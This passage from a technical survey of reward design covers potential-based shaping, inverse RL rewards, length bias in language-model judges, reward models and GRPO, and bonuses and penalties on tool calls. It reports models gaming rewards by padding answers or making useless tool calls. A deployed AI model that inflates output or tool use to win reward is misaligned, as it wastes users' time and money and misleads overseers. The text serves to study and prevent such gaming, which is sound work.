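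Designers also reward good posture, often just to help a robot learn. They usually want these terms to leave the best policy unchanged, as potential-based rewards do. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested whether such rewards help on a simulated humanoid with ten controllable leg joints. All agents received the same baseline reward for speed, smoothness and low torque. Some also received three posture terms, for an upright body, a height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs. These terms were either direct rewards at every step or rewards for the change in the same quantity.

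They trained each version ten times. With potentials, the robot learned marginally faster and ended with a marginally higher baseline reward. The results were also more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct rewards and 2.03 for the baseline alone. The robots with direct rewards stayed very close to the target height, averaging 0.596 metres. Those with potentials averaged 0.639 metres, so the term had less influence on how they finally moved.

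Potentials and direct rewards differed most clearly when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each posture term from a tenth of its normal value to ten times that value. Potentials worked well over a much wider range of weights. Large direct rewards made the robot perfect its posture and neglect running. The reward for staying upright did the most harm, because a runner's body naturally leans and sways.

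These terms were not exact potentials. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99, but training was unstable when the shaping term used it too, so Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in that term. We can split the result into two parts:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \left[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + (1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping. The remainder is a direct reward for posture at 1% of full strength. Increasing the weight tenfold raises this reward to only 10%, which probably explains part of the robustness. Because of the direct reward, the method no longer guarantees that the best policy is unchanged, but the remaining bias is small.

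The comparison doesn't cover the penalties on torque and smoothness, which stayed in their usual form throughout. Making them neutral would defeat their purpose, since the designer wants the robot to give up some speed for gentler motion.

### Going back in *Sonic*

In the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, the player mostly runs to the right, so rewarding movement to the right is an obvious choice. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol et al., 2018) introduced a benchmark that uses levels from the Sonic games to test how well agents transfer what they have learned to new levels. Some of the levels require the player to go back left before continuing.

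Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each pixel it moves right and loses 1 for each pixel it moves left. At pixel 2,000, it reaches a wall. To get past, it must return to pixel 1,500 and take a higher path to the end of the level at pixel 5,000. Without discounting, the detour loses 500 points and then earns 3,500, for a net gain of 3,000.

Discounting can reverse this. If the agent moves 5 pixels per step and γ is 0.99, the walk back loses 317 points. The long run to the right starts 100 steps later, and its discounted value is 183. The detour is therefore worth −134, and the agent does better by standing at the wall and earning nothing. With discounting, the reward no longer comes from a potential, which is the same flaw that the symmetric corridor bonus has.

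Nichol and colleagues solved this by rewarding progress beyond the furthest point reached so far. Moving backwards then carries no penalty, and the agent cannot gain by shuttling back and forth, because each pixel earns a reward only once. In the example, the agent receives no reward for 200 steps and then earns points with a discounted value of 67, so the detour is again better than standing still.

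This reward is still based on the assumption that being further right is better. An agent earns points for entering a dead end on the right and keeps them whether it leaves or runs out of time there. The reward also depends on where the agent has already been, so the same move from the same square can earn points on the first visit and nothing on the second, and the current screen may not show which applies.

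### Rewards that survive a change of body

An agent may also have to work with a different body from the one it trained with, for example after a leg breaks. Its old policy may then fail, but a developer can train a new one if the reward still describes the right goal. Developers can use *inverse reinforcement learning* to try to infer such a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Whether the learned reward transfers to the new body depends partly on whether it is a function of states alone or of states and actions.

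Suppose a robot in a corridor has two buttons. Button A moves it right, towards the goal, and button B moves it left. In every demonstration, the expert presses A until the robot reaches the goal. Either a reward for pressing A or a reward for being at the goal would explain this behaviour. Now someone swaps the buttons, so that A moves the robot left and B moves it right. An agent trained on the first reward moves away from the goal, while an agent trained on the second learns to press B.

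A learned reward can also incorporate a potential, with the same result. On the original robot, pressing A always raises a potential that increases towards the goal, so a network given only the state and the action can learn a positive score for A. After the rewiring, a potential-based term would turn negative when A is pressed, because it depends on where the robot goes, but the learned score for A stays positive.

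*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Fu, Luo and Levine, compared rewards that depend only on the state with rewards that also depend on the action. Their method, AIRL, extracts a reward from a discriminator like the one in adversarial imitation learning. In one test, they changed a maze after learning the reward. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led agents to the goal. Rewards that also depended on actions encouraged agents to take the old path, which was now blocked.

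In the other test, they learned a reward from a healthy simulated "ant" with four legs and used it to train an ant with two disabled legs. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which used the same kind of test, explains that the disabled ant cannot move sideways and has to change its gait to run forward. So a reward for the healthy ant's joint movements would be misleading. With AIRL's state-only reward, the disabled ant learned to move forward again. *f-IRL* (2020) reports a similar success with another method: the ant propped itself on its disabled legs and crawled. But *f-IRL* also reports that its own runs of AIRL did not match the published performance, so the size of AIRL's advantage is uncertain.

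A state-only reward cannot directly represent preferences about actions. If an expert drives gently to save the battery, for example, such a reward cannot penalize force directly. A hand-written energy term can, and it adapts to a new body better than a learned preference for particular joint commands. The energy term measures torque times joint speed, so when an injured robot needs a different gait, the term penalizes the energy that the new gait uses.

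## Response length in language models

After each token, a language model either writes another one or ends its response with a stop token. A reward that rises with length favours continuing over stopping, much like the step scores that led a model to pad its reasoning with empty steps. This reward can come from judges who prefer longer answers or from the training algorithm itself. Users have to wait for, pay for and read the extra text.

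### Judges who favour longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Long Way to Go* how a slight preference for length can grow during training. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions, upvotes on a technical forum, and artificial preferences between replies in conversations.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
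|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

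The longer response won only slightly more than half of the comparisons, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. They had trouble learning from most comparisons. When they were confident, they usually favoured the longer response, even when it was the wrong choice.

Singhal and colleagues compared responses within the same 20-token length band to measure how much of the gain in reward came from length. On general questions, almost all of the gain disappeared. They then replaced the reward model with a rule that scored responses only on how close they came to a target length, and the win rates hardly changed.

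AI judges decided these win rates and may have favoured longer responses, but that bias cannot fully explain them. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer answers to general questions than training on the rule did, yet it won only 48% of comparisons, so the training must have changed more than length.

People still tend to vote for longer answers, though the size of the effect depends on what a study holds fixed. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 votes. Part of this gap reflects differences in model quality, since the three lowest-rated models often gave short answers. List items and bold text mattered more than length after an adjustment for style.

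Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from a French government website where users compare two anonymous models. After adjusting for the model that wrote each answer, its formatting and its language, they found that a length advantage of one standard deviation was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, equivalent to a 52% chance in an otherwise even match.

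Results for AI judges vary more. In a test on medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that answers ranked 1.31 places higher for each doubling in length, and about three places higher in six-turn conversations. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 language models it tested as judges, although their bias towards an answer's position had almost disappeared. But *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. It warns that the result may not hold for other tasks or scoring instructions.

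*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested padding and content separately by padding some answers and cutting others short. Three of its five judges preferred the padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude preferred the shorter ones. When the cuts removed real content, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, which suggests that a judge can favour complete answers without favouring padding.

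### Length bias in reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they prepared a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words and the originals 171. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

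All five reward models showed a length bias, but its direction varied. An older model barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones at their normal length, but usually scored the correct answer higher when that answer was padded. Several newer models made more mistakes when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias in both directions by removing a length-related signal from the reward models' internal activations.

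### How a small bonus lengthens responses

With a KL penalty, as in the tool example, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales. To see why, write out the objective for a single prompt:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $R(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{R(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

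$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

Let $Z$ be the total of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ over all responses, and let $\pi^*(y)$ be each response's share of that total. The objective then equals

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The policy has no influence on $Z$, and the KL divergence is zero if the two policies match and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$. When we compare two responses, $Z$ cancels:

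$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})} \times e^{(R_{\text{long}} - R_{\text{short}})/\beta}$$

Suppose a reward model gives a hidden bonus of 0.05 per 100 tokens and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.05. If two responses are equally good but one is 200 tokens longer, the longer one scores 0.10 more. Training to the optimal policy then multiplies its probability relative to the shorter one by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

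The slight preferences in the comparison data produce score differences that are large relative to β, the weight on the KL penalty. If a reward model learned only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula would put the longer answer's score 0.23 higher. Singhal and colleagues used a β of 0.04, so the best policy would multiply the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by about 300. Training stops well before it reaches the best policy.

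In the example with the hidden bonus, each extra token multiplies a response's weight by $e^{0.01}$, or about 1.01. If the reference model has a 2% chance of stopping after every token, its responses average 50 tokens, and responses under the best policy average about 99. If the chance of stopping is 1%, the average rises from 100 tokens to nearly 20,000.

Real responses usually have a natural end, which limits the effect. If their lengths are roughly normally distributed, the same bonus raises the average by 0.01 times the variance. That is 100 tokens if the standard deviation is 100, and 400 tokens if it is 200. A bonus that barely lengthens short factual answers can therefore make essays much longer, because essays vary more in length.

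### Length bias inside the training algorithm

Even when the reward depends only on correctness, GRPO favours longer wrong answers because it divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length. In the earlier example with two correct answers out of eight, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. That is −0.0058 per token for a wrong answer of 100 tokens and −0.00058 for one of 1,000 tokens, a tenth as much.

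Suppose a model has made a mistake that it will not correct, so its answer will be wrong whether it stops at 100 tokens or continues to 1,000. If training divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, it discourages stopping ten times as strongly as continuing, so continuing becomes relatively more likely. Without the division, both choices would have the same advantage, and training would favour neither. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones, because they get more credit per token.

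Liu and colleagues connect this to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose responses kept getting longer during training. Many researchers thought the model was learning to reflect on its own work, but the division by length may explain part of the growth. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older policy-gradient method whose formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text fills the same fixed length, so the division is harmless.

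Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response's length. Its developers compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics. Under both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward gains slowed, GRPO's responses kept growing, but Dr. GRPO's did not. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. However, Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of no longer dividing by length.

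Other studies support the mechanism but disagree about the size of its effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models trained with a simpler method produced longer outputs when they learned from both correct and incorrect answers than from correct ones alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that high accuracy pushes response length down and low accuracy pushes it up. It describes this bias as minor in GRPO, where the two effects roughly balance, and more serious in GSPO, a related method that limits updates for whole responses rather than single tokens.

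### A fixed price per token

A simple way to limit length is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each token. Like the penalty on tool calls, this can discourage useful work as well as waste. If the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens and a correct answer earns 1, another 2,000 tokens of reasoning reduce the reward by 0.2. Stopping then gives a higher expected reward whether those tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer from 95% to 96% or from 40% to 55%.

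In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues note that fixed penalties on length are hard to tune and do not adapt as a model improves. Their method treats length control as a constraint and adjusts the penalty during training.

A price on all answers can also make a model brief before it is any good. The developers of Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model, used a length reward based on where each answer falls between the shortest and the longest in its group:

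$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of answer $i$. A correct answer earns $\lambda_i$ and a wrong one earns $\min(0, \lambda_i)$, so only the longer wrong answers lose points. Suppose all three answers in a group are wrong and have 100, 300 and 500 tokens. Their length rewards are 0, 0 and −0.5. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 whatever the weight of the length reward. A model can therefore learn to write shorter answers before it learns to solve problems, since many groups early in training contain no correct answer.

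Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, used the Kimi reward from the start of training on logic puzzles, whereas Kimi's developers had applied it only in a later stage. Responses quickly became very short, and accuracy became unstable or fell. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, also saw training collapse with the Kimi reward. When they added a separate length term to the task reward, task performance fell at every weight they tried.

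The forum post *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports that models trained with a length penalty took more shortcuts, but also admitted more often to using a hint. Lamparth and colleagues warn that correcting only for length can push a model towards another fault, such as overconfidence.

### Penalising only correct answers

If only correct answers can earn a reward for brevity, a model gains nothing by shortening a wrong answer. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared this rule with a brevity reward for all answers. Restricting the reward to correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter responses.

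Yuan and colleagues add two more conditions. Their penalty applies only to correct answers that exceed the shortest correct one by more than a set margin, which was 200 tokens for the logic puzzles. It switches off whenever accuracy on the current batch falls more than five percentage points below its best level so far. This lets the model use long responses while it is still learning and shorten them once it is reliable.

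On the logic puzzles, this raised accuracy from 79% to 93% and cut the average response length during training from 1,477 to 889 tokens. The final model used 535 tokens per response, compared with 2,632 without a length reward. In three mathematics setups, average length during training fell by 33%, 11% and 21%, while accuracy changed by −0.1 to +1.7 percentage points. The large accuracy gain on the puzzles may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

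A length penalty can lower accuracy even when it applies only to correct answers. In one of the mathematics setups, an earlier method by Arora and Zanette that also restricts the penalty in this way reduced accuracy from 47.2% to 35.5%.

*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, explains one way that such a penalty can do harm. In its setup, the shorter half of the correct answers earn 1, the longer half earn 0.5 and wrong answers earn 0. If a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, the average reward is $0.75p$. A long correct answer then has a negative advantage when

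$$0.5 < 0.75p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

With 12 correct answers out of 16, the average is 0.5625, so training makes the longer correct answers less likely even though their reasoning is sound. The report's remedy is to replace any negative advantage of a correct answer with zero, so that training no longer discourages long correct answers but still gives short ones extra credit.

### Rescaling the reward

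Many rewards have no clear line between correct and incorrect. A reward model may score one essay 0.78 and another 0.80, for example, so a rule for correct answers cannot apply directly. Li, Lou and colleagues address this with *group relative reward rescaling* (GR³), which multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\hat{R}_i = \frac{R_i}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in the group and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.33, a reward of 1 becomes 0.75 for a response of average length and 0.60 for one twice as long. A reward of 0 stays 0 however short the response is. Measuring length against the group's average allows longer responses on prompts that need them.

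Early in training, they measure how often a response with the group's highest reward and average length keeps an advantage of at least zero. They then choose the largest α for which it almost always does.

The table shows their results for two chat models on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| | Score | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 |
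| with plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| with GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 |
| with plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 |
| with GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 |

Plain GRPO also achieved most of the improvement in score, so the main benefit of GR³ was that it avoided doubling the length of responses. On AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, plain GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 40.1 to 33.9 and nearly tripled the length of its responses. GR³ raised the score to 44.1 and added only about 120 tokens.

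These experiments used one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. Several of the five penalised padding in mathematics, yet training a policy against this one doubled the length of its chat responses. Testing a reward model on one kind of text therefore doesn't reliably predict what a policy will learn from it on another.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, found a weakness in GR³ when rewards are graded. Suppose a group has two responses that score 0.80 and 0.78, and the first is three times as long as the second. With α at 0.3, GR³ rescales their rewards to 0.55 and 0.68. The better response was above the group's average and is now below it, so training makes it less likely.

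On stored responses, GR³ reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages with graded rewards, but only 0.3% when Weng and colleagues converted the same rewards to pass or fail. In their own training runs, GR³ kept 70% to 76% of the improvement from training on quality alone, and responses were about a third shorter. These results are less favourable than the original ones, but the prompts, benchmarks and training algorithm were different.

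Their alternative, QGLAS, calculates advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus only to shorter responses whose advantage is already positive. So length can change how strongly training reinforces a response, but not whether it does. ADOPS similarly stops a bonus from changing which actions look better than average. QGLAS does not need to train a value network to do this, because it compares each response with the group's average.

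QGLAS retained 102% of the quality improvement on Qwen3-4B and 98% on GLM-4.7-Flash, again with responses about a third shorter. Preserving the signs was only part of the reason, since a version that also preserved every sign but gave a bonus of fixed strength retained only 82% on Qwen3-4B. The full method reduces the bonus when the better responses differ clearly in quality, so brevity matters most when they are nearly equal.

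### When extra length improves an answer

Some added length is useful, because a fuller answer may cover a point that a shorter one misses, and longer reasoning may catch an error. A correlation between length and score is therefore not enough to tell whether the higher scores come from these benefits or from padding.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows how a correlation between length and score can mislead. Six AI judges graded answers against a list of criteria. Every judge tended to give longer answers to the same question higher scores, with typical correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But two models had nearly equal average scores, 0.868 and 0.875, even though one wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's. Longer answers to a given question had scored higher because they met more of the criteria.

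Training on rubric criteria can make responses longer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as the model met more criteria that required something to be present. Criteria that required something to be absent had almost no relationship with length. These are correlations and do not show that the criteria caused the growth. Longer responses also contain more claims that could be wrong.

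Comparing training with and without length control gives more direct evidence. When Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for quality alone, its average score on three benchmarks rose from 20.5 to 32.0, with responses of 4,207 tokens. With length control (QGLAS), it scored 32.3 with 2,845 tokens, so it did not need the extra 1,362 tokens to score as well. An AI judge scored some of the tests, and if it favoured longer answers, the comparison would understate how well the shorter ones did.

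An average like this can hide prompts on which length matters. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a response one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time on typical prompts and 66% on some others. Zilinskas and colleagues note that adjusting for length can remove information about quality along with the bias. Their full adjustment for style moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but comparisons with other benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured ability better. The same problem occurs with reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

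## Bonuses and penalties on tool calls

Training software can count a model's tool calls exactly, so developers often reward or penalise calls directly. A call can supply a fact or a calculation that the model would have got wrong, but it also takes time, costs money and adds text that may distract the model. Counting calls does not show which ones were useful.

### The main designs

Let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $n$ be the number of calls in a response, and let $u$ be 1 if the response contains at least one call and 0 otherwise. Most rewards for tool use are versions of these five:

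| Design | Reward |
|---|---|
| Bonus for any call | $y + b\,u$ |
| Bonus only if the answer is right | $y + b\,y\,u$ |
| Price per call | $y - k\,n$ |
| Budget with slack | $y - \alpha\max(0,\ n - B)/B$ |
| Judge of each call | $y - \alpha\,m$ |

The budget $B$ is the number of calls in a reference solution plus a few extra. In the last row, $m$ is the number of calls that a judge, usually another language model, labels unnecessary.

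Paying the bonus only for right answers stops a model from calling a tool and then answering carelessly, but it helps less than one might expect. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p_0$ without the tool and $p_1$ after one call. The call raises the expected reward when

$$\text{any call: } p_1 > p_0 - b \qquad\qquad \text{only if right: } p_1 > \frac{p_0}{1+b}$$

With a bonus of 0.1 and a question that the model gets right 90% of the time without the tool, the first design favours calling the tool unless the call cuts accuracy below 80%, and the second unless it cuts accuracy below 82%. If the model gets the question right only 20% of the time without the tool, the thresholds are 10% and 18%. The second design's condition therefore protects accuracy on hard questions but hardly at all on easy ones. Its average bonus is also largest on easy questions, where the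 model needs the tool least.

The same condition is an advantage when it is applied to a penalty. If a call reduces the reward by $k$ only when the answer is right, the call is worthwhile when $p_1$ exceeds $p_0/(1-k)$. With a penalty of 0.05, a call has to raise accuracy from 90% to 94.7% on the easy question, but only from 20% to 21.1% on the hard one.

### Bonuses for visual agents

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tried a bonus of 0.1 for right answers that included a call. They trained two models that read images and could crop and enlarge part of a picture. By testing the models with and without the tool, they could separate the questions that calls rescued from those that calls spoiled:

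$$\text{gain} = P(\text{fails alone}) \times P(\text{calls}) \times P(\text{right after calling})$$

$$\text{harm} = P(\text{succeeds alone}) \times P(\text{calls}) \times P(\text{wrong after calling})$$

The last two probabilities in each line apply only to the questions in that line's first group. (Offering a tool can also change answers when the model doesn't call it, and the researchers counted that effect separately.)

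Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without a tool, and calling the tool fixes 10% of the answers it would have got wrong but spoils 5% of those it would have got right. If the model calls the tool on 30% of the questions in each group, it gains 1.2 percentage points and loses 0.9, for a net gain of 0.3. Calling the tool on 90% of each group triples both the gain and the loss, for a net gain of 0.9 points. Calling it on 90% of the questions the model would have got wrong, and none of the others, would gain 3.6 points with no loss.

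Qwen2.5-VL had no earlier training with this tool, and the bonus mostly made it call the tool more often, whether or not it could solve the question alone. Gain and harm therefore both rose, while its calls became only modestly better at fixing failures. Qwen3-VL, which its developers had already trained with the tool, changed much less.

Ma and colleagues also inspected questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong after training on outcomes alone. In 82 of 100 failures without a tool call, the model should have called the tool. In the 99 failures with a call, it cropped the wrong region 52 times and answered wrongly despite cropping the right one 37 times. Calling the tool more often could help with the missed calls, but these two kinds of error require better use of the tool.

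*Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) tested a similar bonus on a harder task, judging the three-dimensional layout of a scene from a photograph. The starting model already used a zoom tool in about 20% of its responses and scored 54.5%.

| Training | Responses with a call at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 2% | 59.2% |
| Bonus for right answers with a call | 100% | 59.9% |
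| Tools banned throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
| Outcome plus a reward for variety | 3% | 62.9% |
| Tools banned, plus a reward for variety | 0% | 57.8% |

With the bonus, every response included a tool call, but accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with training on outcomes alone. On a second benchmark of depth and distance, the model with the bonus scored 74.5%, below both the outcome-only model (76.7%) and the starting model (77.6%). Kim and colleagues also tried a bonus that shrinks as calls become common and disappears at a target rate, and they report the same trend.

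The training algorithm, DAPO, may help explain why calling rose to 100%. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups of answers with identical rewards. When every answer in a group is correct, outcome-only training therefore discards the group. With the bonus, the rewards differ if only some of the answers include a call, so the algorithm keeps the group. Because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, even a small bonus pushes the model towards calling as hard as the reward for correctness would push it towards a correct answer.

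Banning tools from the start gave lower accuracy than outcome-only training, even though the outcome-only model eventually almost stopped using them. Kim and colleagues suggest that early calls expose the model to details that improve its later reasoning without the tool. The 1.1-point difference is weak evidence on its own, but the results with the variety reward are consistent with this explanation. That reward, an entropy term that keeps the model's choice of words from becoming too predictable, helped only when the model had access to tools. The 62.9% is the best score during training, however, so it may slightly overstate the method's performance.

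Making more calls also did not lead the model to look at more of the picture. At one point in training, the model with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question as the outcome-only model, but its crops overlapped one another just as much. The variety reward reduced the overlap.

A bonus can also fail to produce calls. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* that models trained with general call bonuses or outcome rewards often average less than one call per episode. A bonus can reinforce only calls that the model already makes, so its effect depends on the starting policy. Kim and colleagues began with a model that had already learned to use its tool.

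Dong and colleagues reward the quality of a call instead. For a zoom, they compare the cropped area with a known target area:

$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + 0.1\,FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the part of the target inside the crop, $FP$ is the irrelevant area inside the crop, and $FN$ is the part of the target outside the crop. If the target covers 100 pixels, a 300-pixel crop that contains all of it scores 0.91, while a 50-pixel crop of half the target scores 0.67. The penalty for a loose crop is small because the crop still contains what the model needs.

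They use these rewards in a separate first stage, then train only on the final answer with the tools still available. When they combined both kinds of reward in one stage, models often reverted to reasoning in text. The method needs known target areas, which are much easier to get for cropping a picture than for searching the web.

### Finishing the task and saving calls

Longer tasks have several parts, so a designer can compare the number of calls with the amount of work completed. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, give an agent a job with $N$ subtasks. If it solves $s$ of them using $n$ calls, its recall is $s/N$ and its precision is essentially $s/n$. Their reward is the harmonic mean of the two, known as F1, which simplifies to

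$$\text{F1} = \frac{2s}{N+n}$$

The three measures rank the same behaviour very differently. For a job with four subtasks:

| What the agent does | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 1 with 1 call | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Solves 4 with 4 calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solves 4 with 6 calls | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Solves 4 with 20 calls | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Suppose another call has a probability $q$ of solving one more subtask. With recall as the reward, the call is worth making whenever $q$ is above zero, because failed calls don't lower the reward. With precision, $q$ must exceed $s/n$. An agent whose calls have all succeeded cannot raise its precision and would lower it with a failed call, so it does best to stop. With F1, $q$ must exceed $s/(N+n)$, which is half the agent's current reward.

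Tian and colleagues trained agents with each reward. With recall alone, the number of turns grew rapidly until training collapsed. With precision alone, the number of turns fell sharply, and training also collapsed later. F1 kept both the number of turns and training stable. However, under F1, solving one subtask with one call still earns more than solving all four with 20, which would be the wrong choice for a user who needs the whole job done.

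*ASTRA* adds irrelevant tools to each task, some similar to the ones the agent needs. Agents trained with only the necessary tools did worst, probably because they never had to reject a tool.

A budget with slack lets an agent explore a little before extra calls are penalised. *Synthesize and Reward* sets the budget at one and a half times the number of calls in the reference solution, rounded up. If the reference uses four calls, the agent can make six without penalty. At the paper's settings, each further call lowers the reward by 0.0125, while completing all the required steps adds 0.5.

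Three versions of this reward gave the following scores for Qwen3-4B on three tests of tool use:

| | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No penalty for extra calls | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Budget without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

On the first two tests, a budget without slack was worse than no penalty. An agent may need to list a user's accounts before transferring money, for example, and a strict budget discourages such calls if the reference solution omits them. The evidence is limited, however, because changing the model that generated the training data lowered the BFCL score by 6.4 points, about as much as removing the slack did.

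### Outcome-only rewards

A developer can avoid setting bonuses or penalties for tool calls by rewarding only the result, so that well-formed but useless calls earn nothing. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an agent a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task and 0 otherwise. They argue that rewards for correct formatting, matching tool names or successful calls can discourage experimentation, and that an agent can exploit them.

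Tool calls can become more common even when training does not reward them directly. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, rewarding only the final answer. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the average rose from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem. Zeng and colleagues estimated a reasonable upper limit from the calls that models made in correct solutions before this training, and the trained models consistently exceeded it.

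With no penalty per call, even a tiny gain in accuracy makes a call worthwhile. Useless calls can also become more common, because GRPO and DAPO give every token in a response the same advantage. If correct responses contain more calls on average than incorrect ones, training reinforces calling in general, including calls that contributed nothing.

By contrast, Kim and colleagues' agents, which were rewarded only for outcomes, almost stopped calling their zoom tool. The tool added little to accuracy on spatial questions, whereas a Python interpreter can do long calculations for a model that makes arithmetic mistakes. The reward function was essentially the same in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from an outcome-only reward alone whether tool use will rise or fall.

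Zeng and colleagues also compared models with and without tools on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On problems that Gemini 3 usually solved without tools, its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5% when it could use them. On those it usually failed, accuracy rose from 11.9% to 62.9%. Part of both changes is probably a statistical artefact, because the researchers sorted the problems using the same attempts that provided the scores without tools. Lucky successes and unlucky failures in those attempts would tend to even out on a second try. But chance can't explain a rise of 51 points, so tools clearly helped on the hard problems.

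They then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per tool call on right answers. Before the penalty, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. A right answer with 16 calls, the most a response could contain, still earned 0.2, so a right answer always earned more than a wrong one.

| Model and test | Accuracy before and after | Calls before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 92.3% → 92.4% | 2.2 → 0.3 |
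| 7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% → 35.8% | 4.5 → 2.3 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% → 24.2% | 8.6 → 2.5 |
| 32B, GSM8K | 94.1% → 94.9% | 0.5 → 0.1 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 56.9% → 59.2% | 3.2 → 1.5 |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 54.7% → 53.3% | 4.1 → 1.7 |

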